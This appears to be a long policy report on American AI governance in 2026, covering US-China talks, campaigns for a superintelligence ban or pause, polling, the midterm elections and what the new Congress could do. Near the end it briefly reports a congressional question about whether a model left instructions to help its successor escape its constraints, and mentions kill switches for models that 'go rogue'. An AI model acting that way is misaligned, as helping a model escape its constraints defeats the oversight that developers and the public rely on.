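On the gradual path to Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the two countries would also warn each other before large training runs. This would give the other country time to object, whereas an incident report arrives after something has gone wrong. The White House doesn't appear to see the channel as a step towards a treaty. After the summit, Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

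### Differing accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) doesn't list any guardrails either. Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

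The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account doesn't record Trump's agreement to Xi's proposal or mention any joint guardrails.

Bessent gave the most specific version on American television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that Trump and Xi agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These rules differ, because an air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an operator would break the first but might comply with the second. The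 second would also let a commander order a large drone attack and leave the drones to choose their targets, since a human would have launched the operation.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In writing from both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | Next exchange by November | Next exchange in November | Yes |
| Incident channel, September | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Yes |
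| Guardrails, November | Trump said some joint ones were needed | Not mentioned | No |
| Human control, November | Bessent said humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi said AI must always remain under human control | No |

Voice of America reported in November that the military understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work. The understanding is a political commitment if both leaders regard it as one, but only the American side has described it. It also wouldn't affect how a company trains, tests or releases a model.

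The Korea Times took the September promise of another exchange to mean the Shenzhen meeting itself, in which case the two presidents could have kept it by discussing AI for a few minutes. Xinhua's account of that meeting mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel by name. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

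### The red lines deadline and Britain's G20 plan

In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, former leaders and other public figures launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with strong enforcement. The organisers' examples included a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding comes closest to such a ban, but it has no public text or means of enforcement. With less than four weeks left in 2026, governments had not reached the agreement.

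Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, will meet in Miami in mid-December, and Trump and Xi are due to see each other there. The summit is the last obvious opportunity before the deadline, but it is not promising because the host, the United States, has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Miliband said that it would make control of AI central to the discussions. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block a declaration, and any that passed would be a political commitment without legal force. Britain's government has also declined to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence in Britain, which makes its international ambitions less convincing.

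A common testing standard might be a realistic aim. If the G20 agreed on how to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, for example, each country could write that test into its own law and decide what happens to a model that fails. The EU already has the legal power to act on such a result.

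## Who is pushing for hard limits and who opposes them

Without a treaty or a federal law, hard limits depend on whether enough people will press governments for the same limit. A coalition here means people who jointly demand a particular measure, not just people who share a worry. A nurse who fears losing her job to a chatbot and an engineer who fears human extinction can applaud the same speech about AI, but a compute cap would do little for the nurse if today's models can already replace her.

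The demands of 2026 ranged from a permanent ban to voluntary guidelines. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles for governing AI, want a ban on superintelligence until two conditions are met. Popular online video creators lead Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition for a global slowdown through international agreements. Some lawmakers want much less. Democrat George Whitesides and Republican Pat Harrigan proposed monitoring how well frontier systems can do AI research by themselves, according to Whitesides' office (*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). Common Dreams reports that on September 3, the day Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced a bill for voluntary guidelines on using AI agents safely.

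| Demand | Main supporters | Would it stop a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban on superintelligence and an immediate pause on other advanced AI | Sanders and Casar | Yes |
| Ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Endorsers of the Declaration, including ControlAI and Pause AI | Yes, if legislators wrote it into law |
| Pause or slowdown | Senators Elizabeth Warren and Elissa Slotkin; Team Human | Yes, if governments enforced it |
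| Compulsory testing or assessment | Hawley and Blumenthal; Trahan and Obernolte | Only under some bills |
| Tools for a later slowdown | AI company staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* | Not until governments used the tools |
| Monitoring or voluntary standards | Whitesides and Harrigan; Gottheimer and Lawler | No |

### Progressive Democrats and opponents of data centres

Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let companies make their technology more advanced if they admit they are losing control of it. Roll Call reports that he fears a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and damage to democratic institutions and the financial system. He also says AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs. Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, told Semafor that people shouldn't lose their freedoms "because of the development of AI". He wants stronger data privacy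 and limits on AI surveillance.

They do more than introduce bills. In August, Casar led dozens of lawmakers in demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breaches, and he later complained that the executives had not answered most of his questions. Sanders convened a Senate briefing on the dangers of AI. According to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026), he also introduced a bill to abolish super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, and urged Democrats to refuse their money.

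Other Democrats have moved towards a pause. Warren backed one on September 16, and Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Slotkin has called for one too. Slotkin also wants a joint congressional committee on AI safety, modelled on the one created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. Representative Ro Khanna, another progressive, has asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would not have to include a pause.

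Opponents of data centres are useful allies for Sanders but may not support the rest of his programme. Ocasio-Cortez held up jars of brown, polluted water at a congressional hearing to argue for the construction moratorium. That argument is about harm to people who live near data centres, and cleaner facilities would address it. In September, House leaders scheduled a vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which is meant to protect households from energy cost increases caused by data centres. That law could satisfy voters whose only complaint is their electricity bill, leaving them no reason to support a ban on superintelligence.

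### The Pro-Human Declaration

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit advocacy group, has done the most to bring left and right together. It organised the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, whose signatories included Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, helped coordinate the Declaration that followed in March 2026. He told Dawn that AI could help humanity flourish but that companies were in a "race to replace" people.

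The Declaration has 33 principles. One repeats the Statement's two conditions for lifting a ban on superintelligence. Others would require off-switches, forbid systems designed to improve themselves autonomously, and require independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that might be hard to control. Executives responsible for catastrophic harm would face criminal penalties. The Declaration sets no compute cap, and its only principle on testing before release concerns chatbots' effects on mental health and "other known harms". Legislators would still have to decide who would enforce these principles and how.

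Much of the text concerns work, family and faith, which helps explain who endorsed it. The labour endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. One principle would require democratic support for decisions about how AI transforms work. Other principles, which oppose replacing family and faith communities with AI and giving AI systems legal personhood, address concerns of religious groups such as the Congress of Christian Leaders. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition from an international campaign group, also points supporters to Pope Leo's first encyclical, which warned of AI's risks to humanity.

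Some prominent endorsements of the Declaration are more limited than they appear. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed as individuals, and their employers are not on the list of endorsing organisations. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the Declaration but said some provisions on liability and competition needed more work.

A text this broad attracts many endorsers partly because each can care about a different part of it. SAG-AFTRA has formally endorsed a conditional ban on superintelligence, but its members might work much harder for a law against copying actors' voices. The endorsement is good evidence that the union doesn't object to a ban, but we can infer little from it about whether the union would fight for one.

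The Pro-Human AI Coalition is a separate body with a similar name. Its more than 50 member organisations want AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Some of its work is designing AI systems and creating demand for them, so its members shouldn't be counted as supporters of a ban unless they have endorsed one elsewhere.

### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

On September 15, the Future of Life Institute brought several hundred people to Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly. Speakers and guests included the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, religious leaders, and parents of children who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026).

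Sanders and Bannon, a White House strategist in Trump's first term, both demanded tougher restrictions and attacked the power of technology companies. Bannon said that Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". But they called for nearly opposite policies towards China. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted the United States to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before regulating it at home (Curi 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). China would have little reason to sign a treaty with a country that had just cut it off from chips.

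They also disagree about who should act. Sanders wants a statute, while Bannon thinks Congress would take too long and told the Assembly, "This is going to have to be executive action" (Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*). An executive order could come sooner, but it would need a president who wanted it, and Trump had made his "hoax" remark the day before Bannon spoke. A later president could also revoke the order.

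Republicans in Congress have found it easier to demand compulsory testing than a pause. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Child safety appeals to conservatives too. In March, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on training crisis counsellors and collecting reports of harm from AI companions, neither of which requires restricting any frontier model.

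### How campaign groups apply pressure

The Future of Life Institute also runs a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign, Protect What's Human. ControlAI drafts legislation, including the British bill that Alex Sobel adapted. PauseAI relies more on volunteers. For *PauseCon US*, PauseAI US invited supporters from across the country to Washington in April to learn how to lobby and to meet their own representatives' staff. Congressional offices can find it hard to ignore even a few constituents who turn up in person, although those constituents may not be typical of the district.

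Team Human has much greater reach. The creators who lead it, including the science channel Kurzgesagt and the engineer Mark Rober, have more than 300 million subscribers between them. That total double-counts people who follow more than one of the channels, and subscribers don't necessarily agree with a channel's politics. The petition asks for a postal code so that each signature can go to the signer's representative. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

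### The House caucus and the "false choice"

On November 19, Whitesides, Republican Nathaniel Moran and Democrat Don Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Whitesides said the debate in Washington was too often a false choice between "doing nothing and banning AI altogether" (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI*, 2026). The caucus plans to endorse existing bipartisan bills, write new ones, and summon developers and experts to brief members after serious incidents.

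Whitesides's contrast is a little unfair to Sanders, whose bill would leave most AI legal. But a lawmaker who wants better models soon, and wants them checked, could reasonably reject both the bill's open-ended pause and the status quo.

The caucus has 26 founding members besides its three co-chairs. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, notes that seven of the 26 are Republicans, even though the White House opposes regulation. The founding members include Casar, Gottheimer, Lieu, Obernolte and Trahan. Since the caucus includes both the sponsor of a permanent ban and the sponsor of voluntary guidelines, membership reveals little about how a representative would vote on a hard limit. Even if all 29 agreed on one, they would need 189 more votes for a majority of the full House.

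Members of Congress also disagree about the states' role in AI policy. When Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025, Beyer said that states were "wisely taking the lead" while Congress was slow (Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response To Trump's AI Order* (2025)). Lieu also objected to the order but emphasised that Congress should make AI policy at the national level. The sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws have more to lose from a weak national law.

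The Alliance for Secure AI is a clearer example of how supporters disagree. It endorsed the Declaration, with its conditional ban on superintelligence, but not the Sanders–Casar bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the bill's sponsors for taking the danger seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". He didn't specify which part of the bill went too far. He may have objected to the permanent ban, since the Declaration would allow its ban to end, or to the unilateral pause, since three weeks earlier he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi.

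More lawmakers are willing to ask for action in general terms. On September 16, ten House members, three of them Republicans, urged their leaders to move quickly on legislation for "AI oversight, security, and transparency" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Eight days later, leaders of the centrist Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) asked Trump to coordinate with China on testing and incident reports. Neither group asked for a cap, ban or pause. Agreement is widest on security measures that don't restrict anyone's models. For example, both Google and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund endorsed the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.

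### What AI company staff and their bosses want

The company staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* made one of the most limited demands, but their knowledge of how the companies work gives them unusual authority. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger both spoke for themselves, not for other staff.

The chief executives have been more specific. By the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published plans for outside testing of frontier models before release:

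- Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. It could block a model from its first day.
- Demis Hassabis prefers a body funded by industry and overseen by the government, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. Its reviews would begin as voluntary and might later become a condition of selling a model.
- Sam Altman proposes an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, and reward those that complied with access to frontier models and markets.

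Only Amodei's agency would clearly impose a hard limit from the start, provided the law defined what the agency could block. Hassabis's body would impose one only if its voluntary stage ended, and the companies funding the body might prefer to delay that.

In September, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic also called for slower development. Amodei still said he would support a pause only if China joined, which he thought unlikely. Until then, he wants democracies to control by law how fast their own companies develop AI, and to hold China back through tighter laboratory security, a crackdown on distillation and chip controls, on which his position is closer to Bannon's than to Sanders's.

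### The case against hard limits

The White House mainly argues that AI will decide which country is most powerful. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump told reporters in September. Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States and become "a threat to every single American". He supports some guardrails but thinks companies should be responsible for safety. If Trump and Johnson are right about competition with China, even a short domestic pause could be a serious mistake.

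Trump's economic argument is that AI and data centres will drive more development than oil or the internet. In the same post, which Solender links to, he claimed that Google was planning a huge plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. If construction rules can drive investment abroad, limits on the models themselves might do so faster. But a law could also apply to any company selling in the United States, wherever it trained its models, and few companies would give up that market.

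Investors and chip makers would bear much of the immediate cost. A company that borrows to build a data centre expects to train and sell better models with it, and a low compute cap would immediately make the data centre less valuable. Ordinary savers would lose money too, since so much of the stock market depends on expectations about AI. Nvidia would sell fewer chips, and a register of every chip would add to the cost of those it did sell. These losses are real, though they don't affect whether the models are dangerous. Announcing a cap well in advance could reduce them, but it would also give developers time to train larger models first.

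Open-source developers have the most to fear from shutdown rules, which could in effect forbid them to publish weights. That could add to the concentration of power that Clément Delangue warned the Security Council about. Supporters of the rules worry about models that nobody can recall, but this worry applies mainly to the most dangerous models. That is an argument for exempting weaker open models and testing the strongest.

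Opponents also warn of government overreach. A department that licenses advanced AI would decide who may build it, and a president could use that power to favour friends or punish critics. Enforcement might require inspectors in laboratories, registers of chip owners and, if methods kept improving, restrictions on what researchers may publish. Trump rejects an international version as a "globalist scheme". Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the Future of Life Institute of doomerism that would slow innovation and help China, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

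Sanders replies that power is already concentrated in "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" whom nobody elected. He has a fair point about the present, but transferring their power to a federal department wouldn't disperse it. Published criteria, short orders and quick appeals would limit abuse better than trust in any particular official. A fixed compute cap leaves officials less discretion than a licence does, although they could still abuse the inspections needed to enforce it.

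Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek it was uncertain whether any legal mechanism existed for a federally mandated, industry-wide pause, and suggested relying more on product liability and export controls. Congress could create the mechanism by statute, as Sanders proposes, so her doubt applies mainly to Bannon's hope for executive action.

### Whether large companies want rules that burden smaller rivals

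*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is meant to control. Critics suspect that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic support safety rules because they already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts needed to comply, while start-ups and open-source developers don't. Outgoing Republican congressman Thomas Massie goes further and accuses technology executives of writing the laws that regulate them and setting up political committees to fund the politicians who pass those laws.

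The charge combines a claim about effects with a claim about motives. As an example of the effect, if certification cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on certification, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40%. But a rule can avoid this by exempting small developers. The FRONTIER Act would largely do so through its revenue tiers, and few small companies can afford a training run large enough for the bill to cover.

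The companies' motives are harder to establish. Lobbying records or internal messages would be the best evidence, particularly if they showed a company opposing exemptions for small rivals. It would also be suspicious if companies supported certification, which they can afford, while fighting any limit that would stop their own next model. The public record is mixed. The three chief executives' plans target only the small class of models that could create catastrophic risks. That is the companies' best defence, because most start-ups don't build such models. The agency Amodei proposes could also block Anthropic's own products, as export controls briefly did in June. Trump unintentionally helped the companies' case when he complained that industry leaders were asking for rules that could bankrupt them.

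Some details still favour the large companies. Hassabis's standards body would depend on money from the firms it judged. Altman's plan would use access to frontier models as a reward, which would make the leading American models more valuable. The single national law that some companies want would also free them from stronger state laws. These details don't prove bad faith, but a legislator shouldn't accept them merely because the companies' warnings about danger are sincere.

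A compute cap or pause could protect the largest developers from competition, even though it restricts them first and so looks like the opposite of regulatory capture. If existing models stayed on sale and nobody could train a better one, today's leaders would keep their customers and newcomers would have no legal way to overtake them. For example, if three companies were selling models trained with 5×10^26 operations when a cap of 10^25 took effect, a fourth would have to compete using a fiftieth of the compute, at least until better methods closed the gap. A government could reduce this advantage by requiring the incumbents to license their models to rivals, or by taxing the extra profits.

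The Declaration's endorsers want rules that AI companies can't unduly influence, but the text contains no method for achieving this. Public funding and a ban on regulators moving straight into company jobs would help. Massie doubts that lawmakers would pass such measures, writing, "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it."

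## Public opinion and the 2026 elections

Members of Congress depend on voters as well as donors, so public opinion could push them towards limits that the AI industry opposes. Polls in 2026 found widespread worry about AI, but people who worry about AI may not want new rules, and those who want rules may not support a pause. Even people who support a pause may not base their vote on it.

### From worry to votes

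Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has some of the most detailed questions. The pollster and the university's schools of computing and business surveyed 1,202 American adults from September 24 to 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) comes from the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites two October polls of voters, one by The New York Times and Siena and the other by Reuters and Ipsos. None of these pollsters is an AI company or a group campaigning about AI.

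| What the question measures | Poll | Question, in summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | Quinnipiac | Could future AI threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Worry | AP-NORC | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Support for rules in general | Quinnipiac | How important is it for the US to set guardrails for AI? | 91% very or somewhat important |
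| Support for rules in general | AP-NORC | How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Support for a specific limit | Quinnipiac | Should companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% yes, 9% no |
| Support for a specific limit | Quinnipiac | What should companies do about the pace of development? (four options) | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
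| Willingness to vote on it | Times/Siena | What is the most important issue in deciding your vote? | Under 0.5% AI or data centres |
| Willingness to vote on it | Reuters/Ipsos | What is the most important problem facing the US? | 3% AI |

Most Americans have some fear that AI could threaten human survival, but when Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Compulsory tests could address both fears, while supporters of a ban on superintelligence are mostly worried about AI acting on its own.

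The 91% who want guardrails do not necessarily support binding limits, because respondents could decide for themselves what "guardrails" meant. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), President Trump announced a deal with technology executives the day before Quinnipiac released its results. The companies would take voluntary steps, including outside safety assessments, and the government would impose no new federal rules. Someone who favored such a deal could still have told Quinnipiac that guardrails were very important.

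However, many Americans would probably not trust the companies to keep such a deal. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. This distrust supports having someone other than the developer set the limit, but it doesn't show that people trust the government to do it. AP-NORC found that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

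The 86% who support independent safety standards come closest to endorsing binding evaluations, since the question included both a requirement and a cost. But it didn't specify whether a model that fell short should result in a fine, a ban on release or some other penalty.

Supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill could cite the question about pace because 77% want companies to stop or slow down, and opponents could cite it because 70% did not choose to stop. The 30% who did chose to stop only "until their safety can be evaluated", which could mean a few months of testing, far short of a permanent ban on superintelligence or a treaty that might last for decades. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a separate September poll, which also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

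### How China and lost innovation affect the answers

Respondents to the Quinnipiac poll overwhelmingly supported safety standards even though the question mentioned slower development, and 81% said safety should come before innovation. But slower development is a vague drawback, and people might answer differently if the question mentioned higher prices, falling share values or a delayed cancer drug.

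According to Claims Journal, 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China. Many of them must therefore want both safety and a lead over China, and the poll doesn't show which they would give up if they had to choose. In AP-NORC's poll, about 80% of adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important for the government, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. This suggests more people would choose human control, but respondents rated each goal separately and didn't have to choose between them.

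A survey experiment could test whether mentioning China changes support for a pause. A pollster would ask a random half of the sample whether they support a pause, and ask the other half the same question with an added warning that China might continue. With a sample the size of Quinnipiac's, the results would have to differ by about seven points for the pollster to be fairly confident that the warning had mattered. Comparing existing polls is less reliable because their questions differ in several ways at once.

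### How few people vote on AI

Almost nobody in the October polls put AI first. In the Times/Siena poll, where people could name any issue, AI and data centres tied for 19th place, while 22% of voters named the economy. The share naming AI and data centres was slightly higher in battleground states, but still below 1%. The Reuters/Ipsos figure is higher, but it measures what people think is the country's biggest problem, and they may choose a candidate for other reasons.

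These questions probably understate AI's influence. A voter whose electricity bill has risen because of a nearby data centre may name the cost of living, and one who fears losing their job to AI may name the economy. Hashim and colleagues also note that AI ranked above crime, gun policy and racism in the Times/Siena battleground poll, although it had affected almost nobody's vote in the previous election.

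A small group can also matter if its members care enough. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, a network of pro-safety political committees, says politics is about "stitching together intense voters". Suppose 300,000 people vote in a district and 1% of them choose entirely on AI. If those 3,000 would otherwise have split evenly, winning them all would improve a candidate's margin by 3,000 votes, enough to decide a close race but not most races. The 3,000 would also have to want the same thing, and opponents of data centres may not agree with people who fear extinction.

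### How candidates used AI

Candidates behaved as if AI could win votes. American parties post suggested messages online for outside groups to use in their advertising. In almost half of the key battleground races for the House, the Democrats' messages mentioned AI and data centres. Democrats often used these messages to attack Republicans for supporting a bill that Democrats said gave data centre developers $80 billion in tax breaks. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics Democrats spent the most on in their advertising, just behind foreign policy.

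Some Republicans also campaigned on the issue. A super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats for their links to data centres, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. At least one campaign mentioned extinction, in a Montana advertisement where the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might kill everyone.

Most of the advertising that Hashim and colleagues describe was about tax breaks, bills and corporate power. A candidate who won after attacking subsidies for data centres would have little reason to think voters wanted a compute cap.

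### The results

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that they took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans. One of the Senate seats was in Kansas, where Democrats had last won a Senate race in 1932. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), written the next morning, said they might end up with 56 of the 100 Senate seats and as many as 261 of the 435 House seats.

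Voters expressed their views most clearly on data centres. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, counts 41 local measures and reports that all but one resulted in a halt, a moratorium or a ban. This description slightly overstates how strict the measures were. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, added a ban to the city's charter, but a measure in Perry, Ohio, only placed financial and operating conditions on large technology companies seeking tax breaks.

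These results match Quinnipiac's finding that 72% would oppose a new data centre in their own community, up from 65% in March. People can oppose a data centre next door and accept one elsewhere, so the results don't show that the country wants to stop building them altogether. Voters in the places that held votes may also have been more hostile to data centres than average, since some of the votes were held in response to particular projects.

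After the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data centre capacity. The elections may therefore slow AI by restricting data centre construction before Congress passes any limit on models.

According to Hashim, the AI industry super PAC Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina, while pro-safety groups "won big". One defeat is weak evidence of what voters think about AI, especially in a year when Republicans lost widely. A pro-safety group that had backed mostly Democrats would have done well whatever voters thought of its cause. The results could still affect Congress if, as Hashim expects, members become less afraid of the industry's money.

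### Whether AI decided the election

Before the vote, safety groups insisted that AI would influence how people voted. Industry-backed groups replied that people did not dislike AI enough for that and accused the safety groups of trying to take credit for wins they had not caused. Afterwards, The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Newsweek quotes Senator Bernie Sanders as saying that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country".

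Hashim concluded that AI had not decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. Sanders could be right about the campaigns even if Hashim is right about the votes, since a party can advertise heavily on a subject without changing the result.

The polls support Hashim's view. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that few people thought either party had an advantage on AI. If voters didn't think Democrats would handle AI better, the issue alone gave them little reason to switch. It could still have helped Democrats indirectly by making Republicans look too close to rich technology companies. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare similar races with and without advertising that linked Republicans to those companies.

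### What the new Congress can do

When the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, Democrats will choose committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote. They will also be able to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. House Democrats lacked that power in August 2026, when they wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath but needed Republican Speaker Mike Johnson to arrange it. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of their questions was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints.

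Representative Greg Casar said before the election that Democrats would call the chief executives of AI companies to testify if they won the House. Such hearings could reveal incidents that companies had not disclosed, but they couldn't stop a company from developing or releasing a model. The House could hold an executive who defied a subpoena in contempt, but the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute.

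The table assumes that Democrats have 56 senators and 261 representatives, that they all vote together, and that every member votes.

| Action | What it takes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a subpoena | Usually a committee majority or its chair | None |
| Reject a presidential nominee | A Senate majority | None |
| Pass most bills | A House majority, and 60 senators to end debate | 4 senators |
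| Override a veto | Two-thirds of each chamber | 11 senators and 29 representatives |
| Approve a treaty | A president willing to make it, and two-thirds of the Senate | 11 senators |

Finding four Republican senators to support a narrow bill may not be hard. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Finding the 11 senators and 29 representatives needed to impose a pause over Trump's veto would be much harder. Congress cannot force a president to negotiate a treaty, however many members support one.

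Congress could also put pressure on Trump by attaching an AI rule to a spending bill, so that he would have to accept the rule or risk a partial government shutdown. The Senate could refuse to confirm officials who wouldn't enforce AI laws. Both tactics can fail, because voters might blame Democrats for a shutdown and a president can fill posts with acting officials.

Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in the first few months of 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act and requires testing and approval for the most powerful models. He thinks Trump might sign it, because Trump hates losing and the companies are softening their opposition. That is possible, but McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects strong opposition from Trump's administration.

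### What Democratic leaders plan

In November, Senator Chris Van Hollen announced that he would challenge Chuck Schumer for the post of majority leader, and AI became an issue in the contest. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to both men asking for a "day-one plan". He wanted outside evaluation of models, measures against cyberattacks and biological threats, and rules to hold companies accountable. He also asked them to consider banning *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. A ban would set a strict limit if the law defined the term well.

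Van Hollen's reply was more definite about testing. He would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). He also wants tighter export controls and more scrutiny of the industry's financing. His plan would become a hard guardrail only if a bad evaluation could block a model.

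Hickenlooper proposes a Senate select committee, while Van Hollen and Elissa Slotkin prefer a bipartisan joint committee of both chambers. Congress could create either without Trump's signature. A specialist committee could build knowledge that most members lack, but hiring staff would take time, and the committee couldn't send a bill to the floor unless Congress gave it that power.

Hakeem Jeffries, whom House Democrats have chosen as the next Speaker, has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) also quotes Schumer's promise to investigate wrongdoing by Nvidia executives and the administration. An inquiry into smuggled chips could strengthen the case for tracking chips, but it wouldn't settle whether to limit what American companies train.

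On November 24, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared their most powerful models could not be released safely. Senators reacted the next day. Mark Kelly called for independent examiners inside the companies, Sanders called for an immediate pause, and Brian Schatz said it was "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until next year (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*).

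In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the party to divide because the Democrats who won are a varied group and agree on little about AI. They also think voters will judge Democrats in 2028 by whether AI policy has improved their daily lives. That gives members a reason to begin with electricity bills and jobs, because voters would notice a lower bill before the next election but might never know that a compute cap had prevented a disaster.
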